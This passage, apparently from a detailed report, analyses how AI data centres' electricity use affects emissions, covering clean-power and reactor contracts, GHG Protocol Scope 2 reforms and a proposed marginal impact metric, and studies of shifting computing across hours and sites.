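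The four companies account for an even larger share of corporate renewables contracts. They signed 16.8 of the 20.4 GW counted in S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026).

Contracted capacity can greatly exceed operating capacity because many of the plants haven't been built yet, so the amount of electricity bought is a better guide. S&P Global estimates that data centres used roughly 270 TWh in 2025 and bought about 180 TWh of clean power through purchase agreements. These figures appear to be for the United States, since the IEA's worldwide estimate of use is 485 TWh. Even when purchases are matched to use over a whole year, these contracts covered only about two thirds of the industry's use.

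Meta is an example of a company expanding both clean and fossil supply. In July 2026, it left a major climate pledge after ten years but said it was still committed to renewable energy (Cawley, 2026, *Meta drops major climate pledge after a decade of membership*). In September, it announced a large solar purchase in Texas. The project is less than half the size of the gas plant planned for Meta's El Paso data centre (Nutall, 2026, *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas*). At average US capacity factors, it would generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the gas plant.

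### New plants, restarted reactors and reactors already running

The next table compares contracts for a constant 100 MW load. In each case, the company buys as much clean power over the year as it uses. The marginal emissions rate is 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 0.4 for solar.

| Plant under contract | Clean power left for others | Net added emissions (t/year) |
|---|---|---|
| New solar farm, fully additional | More by day, less at night | 87,600 |
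| New solar farm that displaces another | Less, by the full 876,000 MWh | 438,000 |
| Restarted reactor that would have stayed closed | No change | 0 |
| Running reactor that would have closed | No change compared with closure | 0 |
| Running reactor that would have stayed open | Less, by the full 876,000 MWh | 438,000 |

The same reasoning applies to new wind farms as to solar farms, except that wind farms also generate at night. Batteries generate no power and lose some of what they store. They reduce emissions if they charge with surplus solar or wind power and later replace gas generation. If they charge with power that other users needed, fossil plants must run more at that time. In a theoretical model by Golden and colleagues, on-site clean power with storage leads developers to build the most new capacity, while unbundled certificates lead to essentially none.

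Microsoft's contract with Constellation supports the restart of the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019. The restart returns clean power to the grid, and that power is additional if nobody else would have paid for the restart. Google has an agreement with Kairos Power, which is developing small reactors. New reactors are more likely than solar farms to be additional, because few other buyers will pay for them. Until they open, other plants have to supply the data centres.

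Contracts that may keep a reactor open are harder to judge. From June 2027, Meta will buy 1,121 MW from the Clinton reactor in Illinois for 20 years, according to Bird & Bird's *Corporate PPA Trends in the Global Market 2025/26* (2025). The contract starts around the time a state subsidy for the plant ends. At the average US nuclear capacity factor, 1,121 MW of capacity generates about 8.9 TWh a year. At 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the contract avoids about 4.5 million tonnes of emissions a year if Clinton would otherwise have closed, but none if another buyer or a new subsidy would have kept it open.

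Even if the contract saves the Clinton reactor, the grid gains only 30 MW of clean power compared with today, from an upgrade planned by the plant's owner, Constellation. Clinton already supplies other users, so if Meta adds as much demand as the plant supplies, fossil plants will have to generate more than they do now. Emissions would also have risen if the reactor had closed, even without Meta's added demand.

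Amazon's contract with Talen Energy is the clearest case of buying from a reactor that already served the grid. It covers 1,920 MW through 2042 from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Talen said the deal would reduce its market risk and its reliance on a federal tax credit for nuclear power, so the plant already had other income to keep it open. If the plant would have kept running without the contract, the additional share is zero. Once Amazon's data centres use the full amount, about 15.3 TWh a year, other plants will have to replace that power for everyone else. At 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the replacement power would add about 7.7 million tonnes of emissions a year, even though Amazon can claim nuclear power for its own use.

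The formula also gives a rough range for the whole industry. At 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the 270 TWh that S&P Global estimates for 2025 added 135 million tonnes. Assuming that additional purchased power avoided 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the net addition was 63 million tonnes if all 180 TWh of purchased power was additional, 99 million if half was, and 135 million if none was. The lowest figure is unlikely because some of that power comes from reactors that were already running.

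## Corporate reporting rules and the proposed marginal impact metric

Companies report the emissions from the electricity they buy as Scope 2, under rules that GHG Protocol writes. The rules don't require companies to estimate how much a new data centre adds to total emissions. GHG Protocol is revising them and may add a separate figure based on marginal emission rates.

### Location-based and market-based emissions

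Most large buyers of clean power have to report two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the average emission rate of the grids where a company operates. The market-based figure depends on the company's contracts and certificates, so it counts certified wind or solar power as zero-emission. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the 2015 guidance always requires the location-based figure and requires the market-based one where contractual information exists.

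A data centre's location-based and market-based emissions can differ widely. At the rates in Google's Gemini study, a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would have emissions of about 302,000 tonnes a year under the location-based method (0.345 tonnes per megawatt-hour) and about 82,000 under the market-based method (0.094). At a marginal rate of 0.5, its demand would add 438,000 tonnes a year, which neither method estimates.

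The market-based rules are loose about time and place. Certificates have to match the time of use "as closely as possible" and come from the same market, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. In practice, companies use certificates from the same year and anywhere in a very large area, such as the European Union or the United States and Canada. A data centre in Virginia can therefore cover its electricity use at midnight with solar power generated in Arizona at noon.

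The same clean power can also end up in two companies' accounts. Suppose the new 100 MW data centre on the first small grid buys certificates from an existing wind farm and reports zero emissions. The grid emits 200 tonnes an hour. If the other users, who draw 1,000 MW, apply the grid average of 0.182 tonnes per MWh, they report 182 tonnes, and 18 tonnes go unreported. To prevent this, they should use the residual mix, which is the emission rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed. Here it is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2, so they report the full 200 tonnes. But where no residual mix is available, the current rules let companies use the grid average.

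### Why marginal rates stay out of Scope 2

GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) on Scope 2 notes that the 2015 guidance defines the location-based method by average emission rates. Scope 2 is one part of a company's inventory, its yearly account of emissions. The other parts are Scope 1 (emissions from the company's own fuel use) and Scope 3 (emissions from its suppliers and products). All three use attributional accounting. GHG Protocol argues that mixing in consequential estimates would make the totals less useful to the regulators and investors who compare them. Companies may publish such estimates separately.

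Marginal shares also don't add up to the total, which is a good reason to keep them out of a system meant to divide up emissions. But without them, no figure in the inventory shows what a new data centre adds. In its *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update*, GHG Protocol acknowledges that inventory totals don't directly represent changes in emissions to the atmosphere, but that companies often use market-based figures in public claims.

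### The October 2025 proposals

GHG Protocol consulted on its revision of the Scope 2 rules from October 2025 to January 2026. It kept both Scope 2 figures and proposed two main changes to the market-based one. Large companies would have to match their certificates to electricity they used in the same hour. The clean power plant would also have to be able to deliver power to where the company uses it. A plant outside the company's grid region might still qualify if neighbouring grids have transmission capacity between them or if contracts show physical delivery, according to *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters.

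Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW around the clock, or 2,400 MWh a day, and buys all the output of a nearby solar farm that generates 300 MW for eight hours each day. With annual matching, the solar farm covers all of the data centre's use. With hourly matching, it covers only 800 MWh a day, or a third. If the residual mix emits 0.3 tonnes per MWh, switching to hourly matching raises the data centre's market-based emissions from zero to 480 tonnes a day.

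If no residual mix is available, companies would have to use a fossil-fuel rate for their unmatched electricity. On the first small grid, if all the other users applied the gas rate of 0.4, they would report 400 tonnes an hour, twice what the grid emits. The rule would work more like a penalty for missing data than a fair way to divide emissions. Users could lower their figures by first claiming a share of the "standard supply", which comes from plants that all of a utility's customers must pay for. A data-centre owner could claim only its own share of this supply, even if it offered to pay for more.

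GHG Protocol also proposed ways to make the rules easier to follow. Companies without hourly meter data could use a standard load profile or spread their yearly use evenly over all hours, which suits a data centre with a steady load. Smaller users would be exempt from hourly matching. In an early analysis, a threshold based on electricity use exempted most of the companies that report through the disclosure platform CDP but still covered the vast majority of the load. AI companies would almost certainly be above any such threshold.

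A legacy clause would keep existing long-term contracts eligible. If the clause lasted as long as the contracts do, AI companies could still be reporting some of today's purchases under the old rules in the 2040s.

For the location-based figure, companies would have to use the most precise average rate that is free, public and from a credible source. This could be an hourly average.

### How the marginal impact metric would work

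Many existing clean power purchases would fail the new matching rules. GHG Protocol's working group, a panel of about 45 experts, therefore proposed a separate metric called Marginal Emissions Impact. A second consultation document, also titled GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025), gives the formula:

emissions impact = sum over all hours of (electricity bought in the hour × marginal emission rate in that hour)

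The next table applies it to the data centre with the solar farm. The grid's average rate is 0.25 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its residual mix rate is 0.3, and its marginal rate is 0.3 during the eight sunny hours and 0.4 during the other sixteen.

| Measure | Calculation | Tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 2,400 × 0.25 | 600 |
| Market-based, annual matching | All 2,400 MWh matched | 0 |
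| Market-based, hourly matching | 1,600 × 0.3 | 480 |
| Proposed impact metric | 2,400 × 0.3 | 720 avoided |
| Emissions added by the data centre's demand | 800 × 0.3 + 1,600 × 0.4 | 880 |
| Net effect, if the solar farm is fully additional | 880 − 720 | 160 |

The proposed metric covers only the company's clean power purchases. If the company doubled its demand and bought no more clean power, its reported impact would still be 720 tonnes avoided. This is the metric's biggest flaw for an industry whose demand is growing as fast as AI's. According to respondents whose comments GHG Protocol summarises, the working group's full proposal also counted the emissions that electricity use adds, and calculated the difference between added and avoided emissions.

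The marginal rate itself would combine two others. The operating margin is the emission rate of existing plants that change their output, which is the short-run marginal rate. The build margin is the emission rate of the plants that companies build or close in response. If w is the weight of the build margin,

marginal rate = w × build margin + (1 − w) × operating margin

GHG Protocol asked for views on several ways to set w. Its own older guidelines use a weight of 1 for plants that supply firm power, or on grids that are chronically short of capacity, and 0 on grids with plenty to spare. For other plants, the weight is

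w = capacity value / (rated capacity × capacity factor), up to a maximum of 1

Capacity value is how much of a plant's capacity grid operators can rely on when power is most needed. If the 300 MW solar farm has a capacity value of 60 MW and averages a third of its full output, w is 60 / (300 × 1/3) = 0.6. The table shows the result for this and three other methods, with an operating margin of 0.3 and a build margin of 0.1.

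| Method | Weight of build margin | Avoided emissions (t/day) |
|---|---|---|
| GHG Protocol's older guidelines | 0.6 | 432 |
| UN default for wind and solar | 0.25 | 600 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 480 |
| Operating margin for five years, then build margin | 0, then 1 | 720, then 240 |

The last method applies to projects that grid planners did not expect. It most closely matches how a grid responds to a lasting change, but it triples the reported benefit in the early years.

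The choice of data could change the results just as much. The consultation lists operating-margin data from PJM, Singularity and WattTime, whose rates for the same hours in PJM differed widely in January 2024. Unless GHG Protocol specifies which data to use, a company could choose the data provider whose rates make its purchases look best.

### Who objected to the metric, and why

GHG Protocol received 185 responses on the consequential methods. Of the 133 respondents who answered the question about the formula, 84 (63%) rejected it. Many objected to the burden of collecting hourly data, while others said the formula was one-sided because it left out the emissions that electricity use adds, so rejecting it did not necessarily mean opposing marginal accounting.

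Respondents generally preferred methods based on past data. For the build margin, 70% of those who answered accepted a rate based on recently built plants, compared with 44% for capacity-expansion models. Recent construction is easier to audit, but it doesn't show which old plants stay open. Where utilities delay coal closures to serve data centres, it could miss much of the effect on emissions.

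The most popular tests of additionality are also easy to check. About 64% wanted to require a regulatory test, which excludes plants that the law already requires. About half wanted to require a timing test, which excludes plants that developers had planned or started before the contract. Only 17% wanted to require a financial analysis, partly because it depends on confidential data. A new solar farm could pass all three tests and still displace another developer's project, as happened in the Princeton model.

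The Center for Resource Solutions (2026), a nonprofit that certifies renewable power, proposed separate figures for short-term avoided emissions, long-term avoided emissions and the net effect of demand and purchases. The net figure is the most useful for a data centre. The nonprofit would not require additionality for the two avoided-emissions figures. This seems a mistake, because Amazon could then report avoiding about 7.7 million tonnes a year, at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, through its contract with the Susquehanna reactor, even if the reactor would have run anyway.

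The impact metric would appear outside Scope 2, in a separate "GHG impact statement" that GHG Protocol plans alongside a physical inventory and a market-based one. In its responses, Carbon Market Watch (2026) also lists a fourth statement, for information other than greenhouse gases. The environmental group ECOS (2026) supports this structure only if the statements are mutually exclusive. Until the rules are final, GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies to report the three kinds of emissions figures separately and not to subtract one from another. A net figure within the impact statement would be compatible with this advice because it would combine two consequential estimates.

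### The July 2026 results and the new timetable

The main Scope 2 consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching as proposed was low, especially among companies and industry groups, while NGOs and academics were split. The deliverability rule had more support, with supporters outnumbering opponents among NGOs, academics, government institutions and consultants, though not among companies. Exemptions and the legacy clause had broad support.

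The low overall support partly reflects who answered. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, and NGOs and academics 13%. GHG Protocol also says it doesn't treat a consultation as a vote.

GHG Protocol describes two views of how the market-based method could cut emissions. Some respondents want few barriers, so that more companies buy clean power. Others want stricter rules, so that purchases finance new plants, and some would accept claims only for power from newer plants. The proposal may not have fully satisfied either group, since it combined strict matching with many exemptions. In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect these different views.

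Letting each company choose its approach could make the figures less comparable. Requiring large companies to report the figures from every approach would be more useful, because the gap between annual and hourly figures shows how much a company relies on power from other hours.

GHG Protocol had promised a second Scope 2 consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. It has since decided to merge its company standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) now schedules a consultation on the combined draft for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. The board will decide in 2027 whether any Scope 2 topics need another round of consultation. ISO's approval requires two thirds of the relevant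 committee's permanent members to vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against.

As of November 2026, GHG Protocol had no Scope 2 consultation open. It had reported strong support for the separate statements in July and summarised almost 500 responses on them in September. Companies would also get time to adjust after publication, so hourly matching is unlikely to become compulsory under these rules before the end of the decade.

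### What the companies' contracts would gain

Google has an obvious interest in hourly matching, which it already pursues. Stauffer describes how the company is expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation. Under hourly rules, competitors that rely on solar power would report higher emissions at night. Google would still have to count its own unmatched hours, so its reported emissions might rise too.

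Amazon, Apple, Schneider Electric and others warned GHG Protocol in a letter that the stricter rules would slow companies' move to clean power. Opponents want hourly matching to be optional, or companies to get credit for the emissions their purchases avoid. Amazon and Meta favour the second approach, which would reward contracts on distant grids with high emissions.

Some of their existing contracts don't fit those positions. The next table compares four kinds of purchase under the hourly proposal and under an impact metric with a timing test.

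| Purchase | Hourly matching on a deliverable grid | Impact metric with a timing test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, running Susquehanna reactor | Counts day and night | No credit |
| Meta, running Clinton reactor | Counts day and night | No credit, unless the rules recognise rescued plants |
| Microsoft, restarted Crane reactor | Counts day and night | Probably full credit |
| New solar farm on a distant coal-heavy grid | Doesn't count | Large credit |

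Amazon's Susquehanna contract would therefore do better under hourly matching, the rule Amazon opposes. The contract also illustrates the main weakness of hourly matching, which is that the contracted plant doesn't have to be new.

The strongest argument for hourly matching is that it rewards storage and clean plants that run at night. GHG Protocol cites support from Europe's association of transmission operators and a report by Britain's grid operator. But it also accepts that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some places, and modelling studies disagree about how much hourly matching helps. GHG Protocol's argument that hourly matching is more accurate is weaker. Power from all plants mixes on the grid, so even a certificate from the right hour doesn't show which plant supplied the data centre. Many respondents therefore see the market-based figure as a record of what a company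 bought, which doesn't require a physical connection to the plant.

Opponents worry mostly about cost and participation. In *Missteps in Proposed Updates to GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 Guidance*, the Center for Resource Solutions argues that the two requirements would raise the cost of clean power, damage markets and restrict access. The exemptions address much of this for smaller buyers, and the likely cost is small compared with an AI company's revenue. Still, if even one of the four largest technology companies signed far fewer contracts because distant projects no longer lowered its Scope 2 figure, the lost contracts could outweigh those signed by many small buyers.

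How a company reports emissions from an on-site gas plant depends on whether it runs the plant or buys the power. If Amazon runs the GW Ranch plant itself, the emissions belong in Scope 1, where the current rules don't let companies use certificates to lower their figure. If another company owned the plant and sold Amazon the power, the emissions would fall under Scope 2, and certificates might reduce the market-based figure to zero, even though the turbines would emit the same amount of CO2. The proposed deliverability rule should close this gap for a site with no grid connection, because no outside plant could deliver power to it.

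### Science-based targets and mandatory reporting

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, has moved faster than GHG Protocol. Its new standards will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). The data centre with the solar farm would have to report 33% hourly matching alongside its claim of 100% renewable power.

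This requirement to disclose the percentage doesn't by itself force a company to raise it. But Holder suggests in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?* (2026) that disclosure could change how companies describe their electricity. SBTi has approved targets for more than 10,000 companies, but membership is voluntary, so an AI company that disliked the result could leave, as Meta left another climate pledge in July 2026.

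Companies have more difficulty avoiding reporting rules that are set in law. More than 40 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan and China, have adopted or proposed plans to adopt IFRS S2, an international accounting standard that relies on GHG Protocol's rules. IFRS S2 requires the location-based figure but not the market-based one. The EU's sustainability reporting rules also draw on GHG Protocol's standards, and California is developing a programme under its SB 253 law that will require companies to disclose Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions.

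None of these laws requires a marginal figure. The location-based figure at least rises when an AI company uses more power on the same grid, whatever certificates it buys. But a company can keep this figure low by building in places like Oregon, where the average rate probably understates the emissions a new data centre adds.

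## Moving computing to other hours and places

A company can also change a data centre's emissions by running some of the computing at a different hour or site. The saving depends on the difference between the marginal emission rates at the two hours or sites, so a company that compares average rates can increase emissions by moving work.

### Which AI work can wait

Running a finished model for users, called inference, mostly can't be delayed because people expect a chatbot to answer within seconds. According to Huang and colleagues, preparing data, training a model and fine-tuning it for a particular task often can be delayed, as long as the work finishes by a deadline. *How data centers can better manage energy use*, an MIT News article by Dizikes (2026), also describes training sites as more flexible than inference sites.

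Fassett is more doubtful about training because an interruption can waste days or weeks of computing. Fassett instead names batch processing and cooling as the flexible loads. Both views may be right, because a planned slowdown, unlike an unplanned stop, loses little work if the operator saves the run's progress first.

Delayed work also needs free chips later. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) assumes that data centres run at about 80% of capacity, which leaves room to catch up. If the chips are already busy every hour, delaying work reduces total computing. At Cleanview's estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year, each megawatt-hour of lost computing costs about $1,100 to $1,400. Even if each lost megawatt-hour avoided half a tonne of CO2, the cost would be more than $2,000 per tonne, far more than any of the estimates for hourly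 matching.

### How a scheduler uses a carbon signal

A carbon-aware scheduler uses a carbon signal, a forecast of the grid's emission rate for each hour. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system. It forecasts the next day's emission rates and computing demand, then sets an hourly limit on each machine cluster's capacity, so that flexible jobs wait when the limit is low.

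Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers*, use a simpler rule that shows how much energy can move. They rank the next day's 24 hours by the signal. A 400 MW data centre then draws 480 MW in the nine best hours, 320 MW in the nine worst and 400 MW in the other six. It still uses 9,600 MWh a day, but 720 MWh of that, or 7.5%, has moved. The effect on emissions is

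tonnes avoided = MWh moved × (marginal rate in the old hour − marginal rate in the new hour)

Moving all 720 MWh from hours when gas is on the margin, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, to hours with surplus wind power would avoid 288 tonnes a day. The data centre's whole demand adds 4,800 tonnes a day at a marginal rate of 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so even this very favourable case cuts its added emissions by only 6%.

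Google's scheduler uses average rates. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), an early study of delaying cloud computing, accepted that marginal rates capture cause and effect better but considered them too uncertain to use. Average rates are also easier to forecast. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared 20 January 2023 with the same weekday a week later, and found that the average rate followed a similar pattern on both days while the marginal rate varied a lot. *CATS* (2026), a scheduling simulator for AI data centres, nevertheless uses marginal rates throughout, because a predictable rate doesn't help if using it moves work to the wrong hours.

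### Two hours that average and marginal rates rank differently

Suppose a scheduler can run a job that uses 100 MWh in either of two hours.

| | Hour A | Hour B |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-free share of supply | 80% | 40% |
| Rest of the supply, also the marginal plants | Coal, 0.9 t/MWh | Gas, 0.4 t/MWh |
| Average rate (t/MWh) | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Marginal rate (t/MWh) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

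Moving the job from hour B to hour A adds 50 tonnes of emissions. Coal plants burn more fuel in hour A, which adds 90 tonnes, and gas plants burn less in hour B, which avoids 40. Calculating with the average rate instead gives a saving of 100 × (0.24 − 0.18) = 6 tonnes.

A windy night can resemble hour A. Coal plants are slow to restart, so some keep running at reduced output overnight and can generate more if demand rises.

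The same conflict appears in company reports. Moving the job from hour A to hour B would cut emissions by 50 tonnes, but a company using hourly average rates would report 6 tonnes more. With a yearly average, moving the job in either direction would not change the reported figure. The GHG Protocol's proposal to require the most precise average rate available could therefore reward companies for moving work to hour A.

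### Simulated savings from moving work in time

Chen and colleagues, at Google and the consultancy Electric Power Engineers, tested several signals on a close replica of the Texas day-ahead market. The replica had nearly 8,900 nodes and was calibrated to 2023 records. They placed one 400 MW data centre in a northern zone with a lot of wind power and another in an eastern zone that relies on coal and gas. For each signal, they compared the grid's emissions with its emissions when the data centres' load was constant.

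They found that scheduling computing by the average emission rate can raise the grid's emissions. Of the common signals, the local electricity price gave the largest yearly emissions savings, but no usable signal was best every day. Choosing a signal each day from local prices and the wind and solar forecast saved up to two to three times as much as following the price alone. The finding about average rates goes against Google's own scheduling practice, which makes it more credible. However, the model gives every gas plant the same emission rate, so it misses any savings from shifting load from an old turbine to an efficient plant.

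Delaying work probably reduces emissions only modestly. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) simulated three sets of computing jobs with emission rates for 158 regions and found average reductions of 2.1%, 0.7% and 2.9%. Earlier studies had reported reductions of up to 40%, partly because they counted only the power that the jobs themselves used, while *OpenDC-STEAM* includes idle machines. By Lawrence Berkeley's figures, an idle server still draws about a third of its full power, so delaying a job moves only the other two thirds. In one of the three sets, jobs also waited 14 hours on average.

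Flexible computing work may be worth more to a company that matches its electricity use hour by hour. Huang and colleagues cite a study of data centres in eight European countries in which each percentage point of flexible load cut the cost of hourly matching by about €1.29 per megawatt-hour, with smaller savings at higher levels of flexibility.

### The MIT study of three US regions

Unlike the Texas simulation and *OpenDC-STEAM*, a study by Knittel and colleagues at MIT accounts for how flexible demand affects which power plants companies build or close. They used GenX, a capacity-expansion model, to project the 2030 grid in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West, which together have 82% of projected US data-centre demand. The journal version of the study is Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*.

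The model treats flexible computing like a battery that stores work:

backlog now = backlog an hour ago + work put off − postponed work done

A negative backlog means the data centre has done work early. The researchers varied how far work could move, from 1 to 24 hours, and the share of flexible work, from 1% to 100%. The papers are unclear about what 100% means. Their introductions say that only 20% of demand can shift, but the published equations contain no such cap. Without that cap, a data centre that normally runs at 80% of capacity could shut down for 4.8 hours a day and catch up in the other 19.2.

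The next table compares full flexibility over 24 hours with no flexibility. The last two rows change an assumption in both cases.

| | Texas | Mid-Atlantic | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar share of generation | 54% | 22% | 33% |
| Change in power-system cost | −5.3% | −4.6% | −2.8% |
| Change in CO2 emissions | −38.5% | +4.2% | −1.8% |
| Change in CO2 if coal plants can't close | −3.3% | +4.5% | +0.2% |
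| Change in CO2 with a carbon price of $10 per tonne | −16.3% | −4.1% | −5.0% |

(The text of both versions puts the increase at up to 3% and includes the West in it. The detailed results in the journal version show 4.2% for the Mid-Atlantic and a small fall in the West.)

Costs fall everywhere because data centres move work away from the hours when power is most expensive, so the grid needs fewer plants that run only at peak times. The effect on emissions depends on which plants gain from the steadier demand. In Texas, flexible demand makes new wind farms more profitable, and coal plants close. In the Mid-Atlantic, it leads to more solar farms and some coal closures, but the remaining coal plants' average utilisation rises from 50% to 59% because they no longer have to reduce their output as much during the day.

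Flexibility adds about 12 million tonnes a year in the Mid-Atlantic, on top of the 47 million that data-centre growth adds without it. In Texas, flexibility saves 58 million tonnes, slightly more than the 55 million that data-centre growth adds. Moving part of the data centres' load between hours could not save that much with the same power plants, so most of the saving must come from changes in which plants are built and closed in the model.

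The Texas result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If coal plants can't close, the saving shrinks from 38.5% to 3.3%. If wind and solar cost 30% more, their share falls from 54% to 21%, and flexibility increases emissions by up to 5%. The model also sets no limit on how many plants developers can build by 2030, which is optimistic given the queues for grid connections.

The increase in the Mid-Atlantic is also sensitive to small changes in generating costs. A carbon price of $10 per tonne raises the cost of coal power by only about $6 per megawatt-hour more than that of gas power. Yet it cuts the region's emissions by a third even without flexibility, and turns the 4.2% increase from flexibility into a 4.1% decrease. Coal and its competitors must have very similar costs in the model, so a modest change in fuel prices could have the same effect.

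Data centres in this model move work to minimise the cost of the whole power system rather than its emissions. The study is a good test of flexibility that operators use to save money, but it doesn't show that a scheduler following marginal emission rates would raise emissions in the Mid-Atlantic.

### Duke University's longer view

The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reports more favourable results from Ross and Ewing at Duke University. They modelled the next 5 to 10 years and found that flexible data centres reduce the need for new combined-cycle gas plants by 10% to 50%. In most scenarios, this flexibility saves the power system $40 billion to $150 billion over the decade. Emissions may rise at first but are generally lower in the long term, even without climate policies.

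Latitude Media reports modelling in which developers would build up to 15% less new gas capacity, or about 12 GW, if data centres left the grid during the most expensive 1% or 2% of hours. The reduction would be nearly 20% if 20% of demand were flexible all year, and almost half if 50% were.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both model which plants get built, and in both, flexibility leads to fewer new gas plants in at least some regions. Avoiding a gas plant lowers emissions only if something cleaner replaces its output. Existing coal plants supply much of the replacement power in MIT's Mid-Atlantic results, while renewables supply most of it in Duke's long-term results.

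Timing probably explains much of the difference. MIT models a single year, 2030, when the Mid-Atlantic still has plenty of coal capacity. Duke follows investment into the mid-2030s, and avoiding a new gas plant in 2029 reduces emissions in every later year. Some of Duke's scenarios also let data centres move work between regions. Ross told Latitude Media that a short-term increase was "entirely possible", which is consistent with MIT's result.

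Duke's long-term decrease is plausible, but it depends on old coal plants eventually closing and on new wind and solar farms getting connected. Utilities and the federal government have been postponing coal closures. The Nicholas Institute describes the study's specific findings as illustrative of broad trends.

### Moving work around the western grid

Cote and Sun tested moves between places as well as hours. On their simulated western grid, they placed eight data centres in cities from Seattle to Denver. Each could raise or lower its load by up to 20%, as long as the combined load over the day stayed the same. A scheduler sent work to the places and hours with the lowest locational marginal rates, which measure how the whole grid's emissions respond to extra demand at one point. The researchers then solved the dispatch again with the new loads and calculated

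accuracy = simulated change in emissions / change predicted from the marginal rates

In the simulation, the reductions were 92% of those predicted for eight data centres of 100 MW and 89% for eight of 200 MW. With only three sites, all in California, the figures were 89% and 86%. The study's claim of "over 85% accuracy" refers to these percentages and does not mean that emissions fell by 85%.

The tonnages in the paper look about 100 times too small. In a related test, Cote and Sun added 200 MW for one hour 1,000 times, a total of 200,000 MWh. The paper reports that emissions rose by 1,094 tonnes, or about 5 kg per MWh, but the average marginal rate is 90 kg per MWh in even the cleanest region. The model may calculate power in units of 100 MW, a common convention in grid studies, which would explain the discrepancy. The error would cancel out in the accuracy percentages.

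With that correction, the eight 100 MW data centres avoid about 383,000 tonnes a year, not the printed 3,833. That is roughly 8% of the emissions their demand adds at the grid's average marginal rate of 0.672 tonnes per megawatt-hour. They save 25% more per megawatt of movable load than the three California sites because their marginal rates cover a wider range. But doubling the size of each data centre raises the total saving by only 79%.

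The scheduler raised Seattle's load in every hour because the Pacific Northwest has very low marginal emission rates in the model. Those rates are doubtful because the model does not limit how much water the dams can use in a year. If gas plants supply Seattle's extra demand, much of the emissions saving disappears. At the other sites, the scheduler moved work mainly to the late night and early morning. Midday solar power helped little there, probably because full transmission lines kept the surplus from reaching the cities.

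When the scheduler followed electricity prices instead, emissions rose slightly, by about 7,900 tonnes after the same correction. Work moved from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where coal made power cheaper. In the Texas simulation, however, price was the best of the common signals. Low prices are a useful sign of low emissions when they come from surplus wind or solar power, but not when they come from cheap coal.

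Both studies favour moving work between places. In Texas, Chen and colleagues found that shifting load between their two sites could save 70% more than shifting it only in time at each site. To do this, a company needs spare chips at both sites, and the sites must be on different parts of the grid.

### Choosing a permanent site

The location of a new data centre affects all of its load, not just the flexible part. Fassett used WattTime's marginal rates to estimate the emissions that a 100 MW data centre running at 95% of capacity would add in each of four places. The data centre would use 100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.95 = 832,200 MWh a year, and dividing each emissions total by this figure gives the implied marginal rate.

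| Location | Added emissions (t/year) | Implied marginal rate (t/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 463,000 | 0.556 |
| Texas | 386,000 | 0.464 |
| Kansas | 358,000 | 0.430 |
| Northern California | 309,000 | 0.371 |

Building in Northern California instead of Virginia would avoid 154,000 tonnes a year, or 33%, a much larger saving than most estimates for shifting work in time. Using average rates would shrink the apparent gap between Virginia and Texas from 17% to 5%, with footprints of 291,000 tonnes at the PJM average of 0.350 and 277,000 tonnes at the Texas average of 0.333.

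Because these rates are short-run, they are a weak guide to a site that will run for decades. Fassett attributes the low rates in Kansas and Northern California to surplus wind and solar power in many hours of the year. A permanent data centre would use up some of that surplus, leaving less for the next one. New power lines or batteries could also use it up.

New power plants could change the ranking. Suppose existing plants supply the Texas data centre for three years at 0.464 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and developers then respond by building mostly wind and solar farms, which lower the rate to 0.2. Over 15 years, the average would be 0.253, or about 210,000 tonnes a year. If the rate in Northern California stayed at 0.371, Texas would be the better site, with emissions almost 100,000 tonnes a year lower. If developers in Texas built gas plants at 0.4 instead, the Texas average would be 0.413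 and Northern California would still be the better site.

Virginia's last place seems more certain than the order of the other three, because its short-run rate is already the highest and delayed closures of fossil plants could keep its long-run rate high too.

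## Emissions caps, connection rules and power-supply conditions

Data centres in Germany and Ohio could draw power from identical gas plants but affect total emissions differently, because the German plant operates under an emissions cap. Governments and regulators can also attach conditions to a new data centre's grid connection, such as a requirement to pay for new power plants. These conditions affect emissions only if they change which plants companies build or run.

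### How a cap offsets a data centre's emissions

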